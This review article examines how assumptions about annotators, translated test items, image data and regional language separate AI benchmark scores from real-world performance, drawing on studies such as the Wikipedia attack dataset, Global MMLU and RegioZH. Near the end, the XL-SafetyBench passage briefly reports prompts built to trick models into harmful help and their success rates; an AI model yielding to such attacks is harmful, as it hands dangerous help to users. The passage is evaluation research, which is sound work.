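# Sociocultural context in AI evaluation: how assumptions about annotators, data and users separate benchmark scores from real-world performance

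## What a benchmark score assumes about people and places

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The items may be mathematics problems, photographs, exam questions or comments from an internet forum. A system answers or labels each item, the scoring rule turns the results into a number, and a public ranking often lists that number alongside other systems' scores. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that benchmark results influence the design, purchase and oversight of AI systems.

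A buyer who relies on a benchmark score is using it to predict how well a system will work for their own customers, patients or readers, but the system may not do as well with them as it did on the test. The difference between a system's performance on a benchmark and its performance in use is called the evaluation–deployment gap, and its causes are partly social. Particular people chose the benchmark's items, wrote the instructions and supplied the answers that count as correct, and the people who later encounter the system may talk, judge and behave differently.

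### One comment, from talk page to score

Software that flags abusive comments is a convenient example because *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) documents nearly every step in building an early dataset for it. The aim was to find the personal attacks among 63 million comments written on English Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. A borderline comment might read, "Did you even read the article before you wrecked it?"

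The comment first has to get into the dataset. Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 comments at random and found that fewer than 1% were attacks, too few to train a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes). So they added 78,126 comments that users blocked by Wikipedia for personal attacks had made around the time of each block, and about 17% of these were attacks. Attacks by users who were never blocked could enter the dataset only through the random sample. Adding the blocked users' comments is a sensible fix, but it works only if those users attack others in much the same way as attackers who aren't blocked. The two groups could differ considerably, since the study later estimated that only about 18% of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week.

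Next, someone has to ask annotators, the people who label data, a question about the comment. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" This method assumes that a wording on which strangers agree also captures what Wikipedia's editors mean by an attack. Agreement doesn't guarantee that. Annotators would agree almost perfectly on "Does the comment contain a swear word?", but that question would miss the imaginary comment.

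Other projects ask whether a comment is "toxic". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would make someone want to leave the conversation. Under this definition, whether the imaginary comment is toxic still depends on who "someone" is.

At least ten workers on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower labelled each Wikipedia comment. They had to pass a test of ten questions and keep their accuracy on further test questions above 70%, which excluded roughly the worst 2%. As well as careless workers, the rule would exclude a careful worker with an unusual idea of what an attack is, though at 2% there can't have been many. In all, 4,053 people labelled comments. Wulczyn and colleagues concede that they knew little about these people, although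 *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that the project did collect their demographic attributes. The researchers worried more that the workers might read a comment differently from the Wikipedia community, whose discussions the labels describe.

Suppose seven of the ten workers call the imaginary comment an attack. Majority voting then labels it an attack, and that label becomes the ground truth, the answer the scorer treats as correct. A system that agrees with the other three workers is marked wrong. This scoring assumes that a right answer exists and that the minority got it wrong. Wulczyn and colleagues had doubts about this, remarking that one can argue there is no single true class. Workers disagreed about most of the comments in their data. Classifiers trained on the share of workers who saw an attack (0.7 here) predicted the majority verdict better than those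 trained on the verdict itself. The researchers still used the majority verdict to compute their main accuracy score, though others have since devised scores that adjust for disagreement.

### How agreement and accuracy become numbers

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same label beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

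Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The correction for chance can make a large difference. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. They used 0 fourteen times and 1 six times, so if their twenty labels were paired at random, about 44% of the pairs would disagree. The observers disagreed on 40% of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

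The Wikipedia labels reached an alpha of 0.45. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8 before they rely on data, and discard data below 0.667. Wulczyn and colleagues describe their figure as in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour, which seems fair and suggests that low agreement is common in this kind of labelling. Alpha cannot show why people disagree. Ten inattentive workers and ten attentive ones with different standards of politeness can produce the same 0.45. More training might reduce inattention, but the label has to represent the differences in standards.

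A classifier usually gives each comment a number between 0 and 1, and evaluators often summarise its performance with the ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The Wikipedia classifier scored about 0.97, so it ranked an attack above a harmless comment about 97 times in 100. Wulczyn and colleagues also used the pooled votes of three annotators to predict the verdict of ten others, and those predictions scored 0.955.

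A moderator needs a cut-off above which to act, and AUC doesn't measure how well a classifier performs at any single cut-off. Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.97, but at the cut-off they chose, precision was 0.63 (63% of flagged comments were attacks, according to the annotators) and recall was also 0.63 (the classifier caught 63% of the attacks). Precision is low because attacks are rare. In 10,000 ordinary comments, about 90 are attacks, of which the classifier catches 57 and misses 33. It wrongly flags only 0.34% of the 9,910 harmless comments, but that still produces 34 false alarms.

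Wulczyn and colleagues ran the classifier over the whole archive, drew conclusions about who makes the attacks and how seldom anyone intervenes, and suggested that similar tools might help moderators sort comments for review. Judgments from a few thousand crowdworkers were thus being extended to the daily work of Wikipedia's editors. The researchers acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they ask who gets to define the truth for the property in question.

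### Evaluation as measurement

Social scientists, too, have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or social status. They call the thing a construct and the procedure used to measure it an operationalization. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this vocabulary to computing and argued that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between constructs and their operationalizations.

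Jacobs and Wallach's best-known case concerns American healthcare programmes that give extra help to the patients with the greatest needs. The models that picked the patients used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But people with poorer access to care have lower costs for the same illness. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, and in one model that researchers examined, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A model can predict costs perfectly and still be wrong about needs. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as always a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence, such as whether the measurements track other trusted measures of the same thing and predict what they ought to predict.

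Their simpler example, a person's height, shows why ten annotators per comment are not enough to ensure accurate labels. The average of many ruler measurements approaches the true height, but only if the errors have no common direction. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging a thousand such profiles will not remove the error. Majority voting has the same limit. Ten annotators can cancel out one another's random mistakes, but if they all share a notion of rudeness that the forum's members don't, the majority label will still reflect it.

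In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to systems that generate text. They separate four levels: the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instruments (instructions, classifiers, scoring rules) and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad idea to the instruments. The fuller version, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only at a high level, so the crowdworkers had to fill in the rest. Workers could disagree about whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and the score would not show that disagreement.

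Writing the definition down first is useful because people who can't read code can then argue with it. Wallach and colleagues describe a definition of demeaning text that left out calling disabled people "inspirational", a pattern disabled people might well have raised. The same reasoning applies to tests that seem unrelated to culture. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, give the example of email writing. In Korea, a professional email to a superior often opens with a remark on the season or the weather, and a scoring rule based on English business prose doesn't account for this.

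External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places and conditions. A filter that measures attacks well on English Wikipedia's discussion pages may not work on a gaming forum. Wallach and colleagues trace this to sampling. A result carries over to the population that the test items represent, so an evaluator has to say which population that is, for example typical use or deliberate misuse. What a user types to a conversational system depends on what the system has just written, so replaying an old chatbot's logs isn't enough to show how people will fare with a new one.

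Wallach and colleagues also answer an objection they say they have heard in conversation, that current evaluations may be flawed but they "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough as the systems enter more and more real settings. This argument concerns the stakes and doesn't show how large the errors are. Showing that takes data from particular cases, which a framework can't supply. The framework does establish that a high score has no fixed meaning until someone has checked the links. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, starts from the same premise, that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading where construct validity is low.

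### What researchers leave unstated

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, published between 2017 and 2021, to see what researchers report. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same source distribution as the training data, and 53 used data from elsewhere (some did both). Only 26 gave error bars.

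For comparing two learning methods this is mostly reasonable, as Hutchinson and colleagues accept. The trouble starts when someone takes the result as advice on whether to install the model. To get from "how will this model behave among the people and systems around it?" to "what is its accuracy on this sample?", they argue, one has to accept six things, here applied to the comment filter:

- Only consequences count. How the annotators fared, or whether the commenters agreed to the use of their words, drops out.
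- The model's inputs and the correct labels contain all the context that matters. Moderators, appeals and users who learn to dodge the filter drop out.
- Once the model has given its output, the evaluator can forget the input. Nobody then asks what sort of comment the errors fall on.
- Harms and benefits fit on one numerical scale and add up across people.
- All errors are equally bad. Deleting a harmless remark costs the same as leaving up a threat.
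- The test data resemble the data in use.

Some of these assumptions are technical and some are moral, and anyone who relies on a single accuracy figure accepts them all. Perhaps the easiest to detect is the assumption that it doesn't matter which inputs a model gets wrong. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a public comment-scoring service, on 77,000 artificial sentences. Among sentences with the word "gay", it separated toxic from harmless very well, with an AUC of 0.98. But when they compared harmless sentences containing that word with toxic sentences from the rest of the test, the AUC fell to 0.57. The same comparison for "homosexual" gave 0.43, which is worse than chance. A later version, trained to reduce the problem, reached 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual". An evaluator who looked only at one overall score could have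 missed this problem. Borkan and colleagues note that even their check assumes the labels are reliable.

Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed a small number of papers, classified the papers themselves, and stopped before chatbots came into mass use. Their survey is good evidence of a habit among researchers, but it does not measure how misleading a typical score is or cover companies' unpublished tests.

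### Three ways for a good score to disappoint

Suppose a forum installs the comment filter and its moderators are unhappy with it. There are at least three possible explanations, each calling for a different fix, but people tend to give only one, such as "the benchmark was biased".

The test may have measured the wrong thing. Perhaps the moderators need to know which comments drive newcomers away, and "personal attack" is a poor stand-in for that. In that case, collecting more labels of the same kind would waste money. Or the test may have measured attacks well on Wikipedia, but the forum's people and material differ from Wikipedia's. For example, its members may tease each other in ways that outsiders read as hostile. The moderators can check this inexpensively by having members relabel a sample of their own comments and then scoring the filter again.

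The filter may also simply not be good enough. The precision of 0.63 is a fair illustration, because it was measured on Wikipedia comments labeled by the same pool of crowdworkers. Such a filter would annoy a moderator even without any cultural differences, and a careful reader of the original results could have predicted this. The illustration is imperfect, because some of those errors will be comments on which the workers themselves split six to four. One bad month on the forum isn't enough evidence to distinguish these explanations, and they can all be true.

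When a system scores close to the maximum, lack of capability becomes a less likely explanation for poor results in real use, at least for tasks like those on the test. Schwartz and colleagues use "saturation" for the point at which further gains on a test no longer bring meaningful advances. Near that point, a high score alone is weaker evidence of usefulness, since most of the leading systems have one. A model that names the right illness from a written case may still fail to help a patient who consults it understand what is wrong, and a few more points on the test would not change that.

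## Where test questions and images come from, and what translation changes

Benchmark makers often build tests from material that already exists. Exam questions are popular because they come with an answer key, and photographs are easy to collect from websites where people have already tagged them. But a test built from one country's exams mostly shows how well a system would do on that country's exams.

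The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are underrepresented even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. The article argues that AI models are less accurate in those languages as a result, because they learn from web text. Measuring how much less accurate they are requires a test in each language, and the cheapest way to get one is to translate an English test.

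### An American exam in Hindi

Developers probably translate MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) more often than any other test. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, all taken from English-language sources. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) checked how many questions depend on knowing about a particular place or culture.

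Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 annotators, both paid professionals and volunteers. The annotators read the English originals and tagged any question whose correct answer required knowledge of a culture (such as its customs or values), a region, or a regional dialect of English. For these questions, they also picked the culture or region from a menu. At least three people reviewed each question, and a tag counted if at least half of them applied it. The researchers called a question culturally sensitive if it had any of these tags and culturally agnostic if it had none.

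By this definition, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. Of those that annotators tagged with a single region, 64.5% were tagged North America and 20.4% Europe. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were Western, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. Nearly three-quarters of the Western questions were about the United States.

The share of sensitive questions was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Every sampled question in the subject "Moral Scenarios" counted as sensitive, because the instructions ask for a judgement by the moral standards of the US. Translating those instructions into Hindi produces a test of whether a model can describe American morals in Hindi. By contrast, a Hindi score in computer security has little to do with American culture, since none of the sampled questions in that subject was tagged as sensitive.

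Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in each language, first on the whole sample and then on each subset. On average, 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, by 3.7 places in total, while 5.7 changed rank on the sensitive questions, by 7.3 places in total. They conclude that progress on translated MMLU is not enough to show how well models perform across languages.

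The evidence from the rankings is weaker than it looks. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample behind the original ranking, so a ranking based on them alone could hardly differ much from the original. There are fewer than half as many sensitive questions, so chance affects their ranking more. The subsets also test different subjects, with 56% of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities, against 10% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at philosophy and bad at physics would rank higher on the sensitive questions regardless of what it knew about America. The models that moved shifted by just over one place on average. Singh and colleagues also built a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, and the sensitive questions still changed the rankings more. This helps with the first two problems. The 28% figure and the American slant seem well supported, and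 the effect on rankings seems real but small.

Locally written exams may predict users' opinions of models better than translated exams do. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' test scores with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. For Chinese, the correlation with votes was 0.68 for CMMLU, a test written in Chinese, and 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of MMLU.

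Questions from local exams still test exam knowledge rather than everyday use. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) classified the mistakes that one large Qwen model made on INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions in 44 languages. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the errors occurred because the model lacked facts, not because it misunderstood the question. Such a score is a poor guide to how well the model would help someone write a letter in Bengali. Some developers now commission new questions from local experts instead, as OpenAI did for IndQA, its test of Indian languages and culture.

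### How translation breaks a question

When someone translates a benchmark, the answer key usually stays as it was. If the translation changes the question, the key still holds the answer to the English one. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, documents a clear case in Bengali. The item is a word problem about the percentage of puppies that have spots, and it goes wrong as follows:

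1. The English text gives each of Ibrahim's dogs "13 puppies with spots". He has 702 puppies, so all 702 count as spotted. Together with 99 other spotted puppies, that makes 801 out of 900, and the answer key says 89%.
2. The Bengali text says only "13 puppies". The spots have disappeared.
3. A model that reads the Bengali correctly counts 99 spotted puppies out of 900 and answers 11%.
4. The scorer compares 11% with 89% and marks the model wrong.

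All twelve models Beesetty tested scored zero on the two Bengali items with this fault, and zero on the Chinese versions, which had lost the same words. Several were poor at mathematics in every language and might have failed anyway, but three of the twelve got more than 67% of the whole test right. These were the only Bengali items in the test, so a table of scores by language would have shown 0% for Bengali, and a reader could easily have concluded that the models can't do mathematics in that language.

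The fault was also hard to detect. Beesetty had checked that the same numbers appeared in every translation, and they did. The LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores outputs in place of a person) used to explain the models' errors then obscured the fault further. In 27 of 32 Bengali and Chinese cases, it attributed the error to the model noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it. Two rounds of native speakers gave this explanation in only 4 and 8 of those cases, and one reviewer remarked, unprompted, that the text didn't mention spots.

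Errors like this are fairly common. For *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test of whether models can turn questions into database queries, native speakers compared translations in five Indian languages with the originals. An estimated 8% of questions overall had changed meaning, ranging from 5% in Hindi to 12.7% in Marathi. In every language but Marathi, at least three-quarters of the faulty translations would have passed automatic quality scoring.

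Some translation errors make a question easier. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) describe how grammar can hint at an answer when the options complete a sentence and the language has gendered adjectives. An adjective's ending may fit only one option, so a model can pick the right answer from the grammar alone, or the wrong one if the ending misleads. They also found that translators often process the question and its options separately, so the two no longer fit together. They criticise Global MMLU for this, citing its Ukrainian version.

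Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how translation errors affect accuracy on five benchmarks machine-translated into European languages. In one French item, "wrong" in the moral sense had become "faux", meaning factually false. In a Danish one, a shorter stopping distance had become a shorter stopping time. Accuracy was about 6 to 11 percentage points lower on items with translation errors, after they allowed for faults in the English and for whether the model could solve the English version. Removing the estimated effect left the ranking of the models mostly unchanged. So a Danish company can probably still use a translated benchmark to choose between two models, but the score isn't a reliable guide to how often the chosen model will be wrong.

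Human translation can improve a test, though it may lower scores as well as raise them. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated Yoruba than on Yoruba written by human translators. They suggest that much of the Yoruba in the models' training data was machine-translated. If they are right, a machine-translated test overstates a model's ability in the languages where users most need to be warned about its weaknesses.

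Questions written locally avoid translation errors but can still contain careless mistakes. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) examined MILU, a benchmark of questions from Indian exams, and found some questions that refer to a missing chart and 156 with duplicate answer options.

### Photographs and household income

Test images also come from particular places, though they need no translation. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial image-recognition services and one research model on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each family's income. A system was counted as right if any of its top five labels matched the item, as judged by annotators who all lived in the United States.

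Image-recognition accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for homes with more than $3,500. It was roughly 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Microsoft's service returned the labels "cheese", "bread" and "cake" for a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal.

DeVries and colleagues offer two main explanations. Popular image collections contain too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Their makers also used English words to search for images, and searching with the Hindi word for an object or event can return pictures that look quite different.

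The labels may also explain part of the gap. Dollar Street sometimes names an item by its purpose, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot used to keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" has recognised the object but gets no credit. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by adding two descriptions to each photograph. A straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed" is also described as a "straw mat" and an "object used for sleeping".

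The 2019 systems are long out of date, and newer ones are better. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the largest model's error rate on Dollar Street fell from 64.6% to 53.7% in one kind of test as its training data grew to 100 billion examples, and from 50.0% to 47.4% in another. These tests are harder than the 2019 one, so their error rates aren't comparable with it. Overall error rates also don't show which homes benefited. *STAMP* (2026) found that better image models improved on every income group but gained more percentage points on richer homes, which suggests that general progress doesn't close the gap. This may or may not hold for the chat assistants to which people now show photographs.

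### One language, five regions

A benchmark can be in the right language but the wrong variety of it. In Malaysia and Singapore, for instance, the Chinese words for "kick a ball" can also mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A model trained only on standard Chinese will misinterpret a coffee shop order that uses this term as a request to play football.

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,607 multiple-choice questions about such expressions, covering mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Native speakers from each region wrote the questions, and three experts in Chinese linguistics reviewed them. Each question gives a short conversational scenario, and the model must choose every option that fits the local meaning and no others. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models and also reported a human score for each region. The table gives the percentage of questions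 answered correctly.

| Region | Average of 11 models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 81.9 | 77.6 | 83.4 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 81.5 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 42.7 | 57.7 | 79.5 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise the 29.4-point gap between the average scores for Taiwan and Singapore. Those averages include some small, weak models, one of which scored 6.3% on Hong Kong. Each region's best model came within five points of the human score, except in Singapore, where it was nearly 22 points behind. But no model was best in every region. A company in Hong Kong that chose GPT-5.1 for its 81% on mainland expressions would get a model that scored 61.5% on local ones. SEA-LION, a model designed for South-East Asia, scored 67.7% on the mainland questions and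 8.5% on those from Hong Kong.

Each region has its own questions, but Singapore's are probably not harder than Malaysia's, since people scored slightly better on them. Some of the failures also depend on how the user asks. When Zheng and colleagues told five of the models to act as experts, accuracy on the Hong Kong and Singapore questions rose by just under four points on average, which suggests that the models' answers without this instruction didn't reflect everything they had learned.

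Every question in RegioZH contains an expression chosen for being local, but most messages from a user in Singapore won't contain one, so the scores don't measure how well a model handles everyday Chinese in each region. RegioZH also tests only whether models understand regional language, so it doesn't cover the separate problems dialect causes when annotators decide whether a comment is toxic.

### Do stronger models close the gaps unaided?

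The best evidence that these problems may resolve themselves as models improve comes from *Mind the Gap... or Not?* by Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025). They studied MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 initially scored 97.6% in English but only 80% in French, which is surprisingly low for a language with so much text online.

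Much of the difference came from the scoring program. It read "2.000", which a French speaker may write for two thousand, as 2. It also failed to match Bengali numerals with the digits in the answer key. The translations contained errors too. In one German problem, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass". After Peter and colleagues fixed the scoring and the questions, GPT-5 got 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. The Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, rose from 45.2% to 91.2%. For each of the three strongest models, the scores in the best and worst languages now differed by at most two points.

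Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations by finding questions that most of the strong models got wrong, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. This would catch real errors, but it could also simplify questions that were correct and merely hard for models in that language. The scoring fixes don't have this weakness, and they account for more than half of the French improvement. Even after all the corrections, the smaller model GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

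Other recent tests also show small gaps between languages for the leading commercial models and large ones for the rest. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the commercial models averaged between 79% and 84%, and no open or specialised medical model averaged more than 60%. *LoWAgent* (2026) had models carry out tasks on websites. When the language changed from English to one with little online text, one of Google's cheaper Gemini models lost only 1.5 to 7.3 points, while open models lost much more. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy therefore can't assume that the best commercial models' results apply to its own model.

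These comparisons are between models available at about the same time. *M-GATE* (2026) follows successive releases. The average translation score for languages with little online text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The score for widely used languages, which had little room to improve, went from 0.82 to 0.85. It is hard to say whether the improvement happened "unaided", because developers add text in more languages as well as making models larger, and release dates can't separate the two effects.

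The gap in mathematics also persists in some cases. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) broke models' solutions into steps and found that models did worse in languages with less available text at every stage: picking out the numbers, doing the intermediate calculations and reaching the final answer. The effect was largest for the final answer, so better reading of the question alone wouldn't close the gap.

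Models' local knowledge may improve more slowly than their language skills. Zheng and colleagues used an LLM judge to sort the errors of three open models on RegioZH. The weakest, SeaLLMs, failed 58% of the questions, and the strongest, Qwen3-30B, failed 39%. Most of the difference was in vocabulary errors, which SeaLLMs made on about 39% of all questions and Qwen3-30B on 23%. Errors about social customs and institutions, such as how public and private hospitals differ in Hong Kong, occurred on about 10% of all questions for SeaLLMs and 12% for Qwen3-30B.

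## Tests written to measure cultural knowledge, and what they leave out

Some benchmark makers try to measure cultural knowledge directly, with questions about a region's food, history and manners. Each question needs a correct answer, so someone has to decide what people in the region would say. OpenAI relied on prominent experts, a group of Bangladeshi researchers relied on a handful of native speakers, and an international team used a language model whose suggestions native speakers then vetted.

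### Questions that models had already failed

According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote the 2,278 questions in IndQA, a test of Indian culture and everyday life. The questions are in 12 languages, including Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), and cover ten fields, from food and religion to law and sport. The experts included a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who specialises in the temples of Odisha. For each question, the expert also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. An LLM judge checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the share of available points it earns. For a hypothetical question about a temple, a response might earn partial credit by getting two points for naming the style but missing one for explaining a carving.

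OpenAI tested each question on its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of them failed. According to the exam-preparation site Adda247, GPT-5 scored highest at the launch in November 2025 with 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 34.3%, and Grok 4 scored 28.5%. All of these models have since had successors.

GPT-5's score of 34.9% is low partly because IndQA left out questions that models could already answer, which would lower scores on any subject. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 knew about a third of what an educated Indian knows. GPT-5 scored about 45% on IndQA's Hindi questions and 91 on the general Hindi index in Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language*. Some of that difference must come from the harder cultural content and some from the filtering, but the two scores aren't enough to tell how much comes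 from each.

OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare its models with others or to compare performance across languages. The filtering may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, so GPT-5's narrow lead over Gemini is weak evidence of which model has more cultural knowledge. The questions also differ from language to language. The Bengali and Telugu experts may have written harder questions, which could explain the low scores that Adda247 took as a sign of gaps in the models.

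OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models. Even this use is slightly compromised, because OpenAI used GPT-4o to help select the questions but used GPT-5 only partly, which exaggerates GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o's score of 20.3%. The progress is probably real, since the older GPT-4 Turbo scored only 12.1% and was not used to select questions.

### Three words for "you"

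Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is respectful and suits elders, officials and strangers, *tumi* suits peers, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. Choosing the wrong one can make an otherwise correct sentence rude. *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether models choose well. Of its 1,719 items, 982 cover forms of address, 345 are puzzles about family relationships and 392 cover social customs, such as pressing food on a guest who politely declines it.

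In one item, an elderly aunt affectionately questions her young niece, and the model must pick the aunt's word for "you". In another, it must pick what a man named Kabir would call his mother's sister. The options include *khala*, which Muslims use, and *mashi*, which Hindus use, so the model has to infer his religion from his name.

Six lifelong residents of Bangladesh thought up the situations, and two annotators labelled each item independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 (Cohen's kappa). For the 590 items about "you", annotators could accept a second pronoun as well as their first choice, and a model got credit for either. Random guessing would score about 42% on those items and 25% on the rest.

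Of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on forms of address (81.2%) and family relationships (92.5%), and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on customs (86.7%). All twelve date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Most models were too polite far more often than too familiar, and they made most of these mistakes when an older person was speaking to a younger one or the setting was informal. Sijan and colleagues suspect that the models learned mainly from formal Bangla. When models confused the family terms of different religions, they more often gave Hindu speakers Muslim terms than the reverse. This imbalance was statistically significant for eleven of the twelve models, though each made only 24 to 65 such errors.

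The family puzzles may measure logic as much as culture. In one, Nargis is Reshma's mother and Tanim is Reshma's brother, and the model must say what Tanim is to Nargis. The answer, "son", would be the same in English. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores rose by 24 points on these puzzles, 5 on address and 1 on customs, as one would expect if the newer model had mostly become better at reasoning.

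Sijan and colleagues tested only the standard colloquial language. Speakers of Sylheti or Chittagonian may use different pronouns and family terms, and the benchmark can mark a model wrong for using them.

### A taboo in the middle of a request

In Türkiye, many people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. A visitor who doesn't know this is unlikely to ask an assistant about it, but might mention planning to throw bread away while asking for help with something else. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) contains 1,000 requests of this kind for ten countries, each with a cultural problem hidden among other details. The team came from the Korean company AIM Intelligence, Microsoft and other organisations.

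A language model with web search proposed the taboos and wrote the requests, and two native speakers per country chose among them. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response explicitly recognised the problem, and it agreed with human judges on 87.6% of a sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the most problems (76.1%) and Llama 4 Maverick the fewest (11.5%). Ten leading models averaged 69.5% for the United States and 37.7% for India.

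The same ten models recognised an average of 83.2% of the problems when the user's message was short and contained little except the offending plan, but 49.9% when the plan was part of a longer task. Every model did worse with the longer task. This suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, which a test made only of direct questions would have missed.

XL-SafetyBench also has 4,500 prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful help. Across the ten models, those that resisted more of these attacks also tended to detect more cultural problems (a correlation of 0.74). Three models with downloadable weights account for much of this correlation, which was only 0.27 and not statistically significant among the other seven. The attacks succeeded 43% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best at detecting cultural problems, and 31% of the time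 against Grok 4.20, which detected only a quarter of the cultural problems.

Choi and colleagues conclude that developers should report the two results separately. That is sensible, although seven models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated. They also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and most detected fewer than 15% of the cultural problems. Several of these appeared to resist attacks well only because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent.

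### The anthropological objection

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines about 20 earlier benchmarks and identifies four ways of framing culture. Some benchmarks treat it as knowledge, such as facts about foods and holidays. Others treat it as preference, meaning the values that a group reports in surveys. The rest treat it as dynamics, meaning what people do in particular situations, or as bias, meaning the stereotypes that a model repeats. Most prominent benchmarks use the first two framings, but anthropologists tend to study culture as something people keep doing, changing and arguing about.

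The preference framing also has a reliability problem. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) examined studies that use a values survey to place models on a map of the world's cultures. Telling a model to be friendly or combative shifted its position by about as much as the cultural differences the map is meant to show. For many combinations of model and question, the answers were too unstable to support any claim about culture.

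AlKhamissi and colleagues also list six faults. The table counts the benchmarks they marked for each, out of the 21 in their own table.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Material comes from sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people's labels stand for a whole group | 16 |
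| Moral simplification | Rating scales or yes/no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Countries as cultures | National borders stand for cultural ones | 6 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer becomes the correct one | 6 |
| Missing context | Questions leave out the history or situation behind a custom | 4 |

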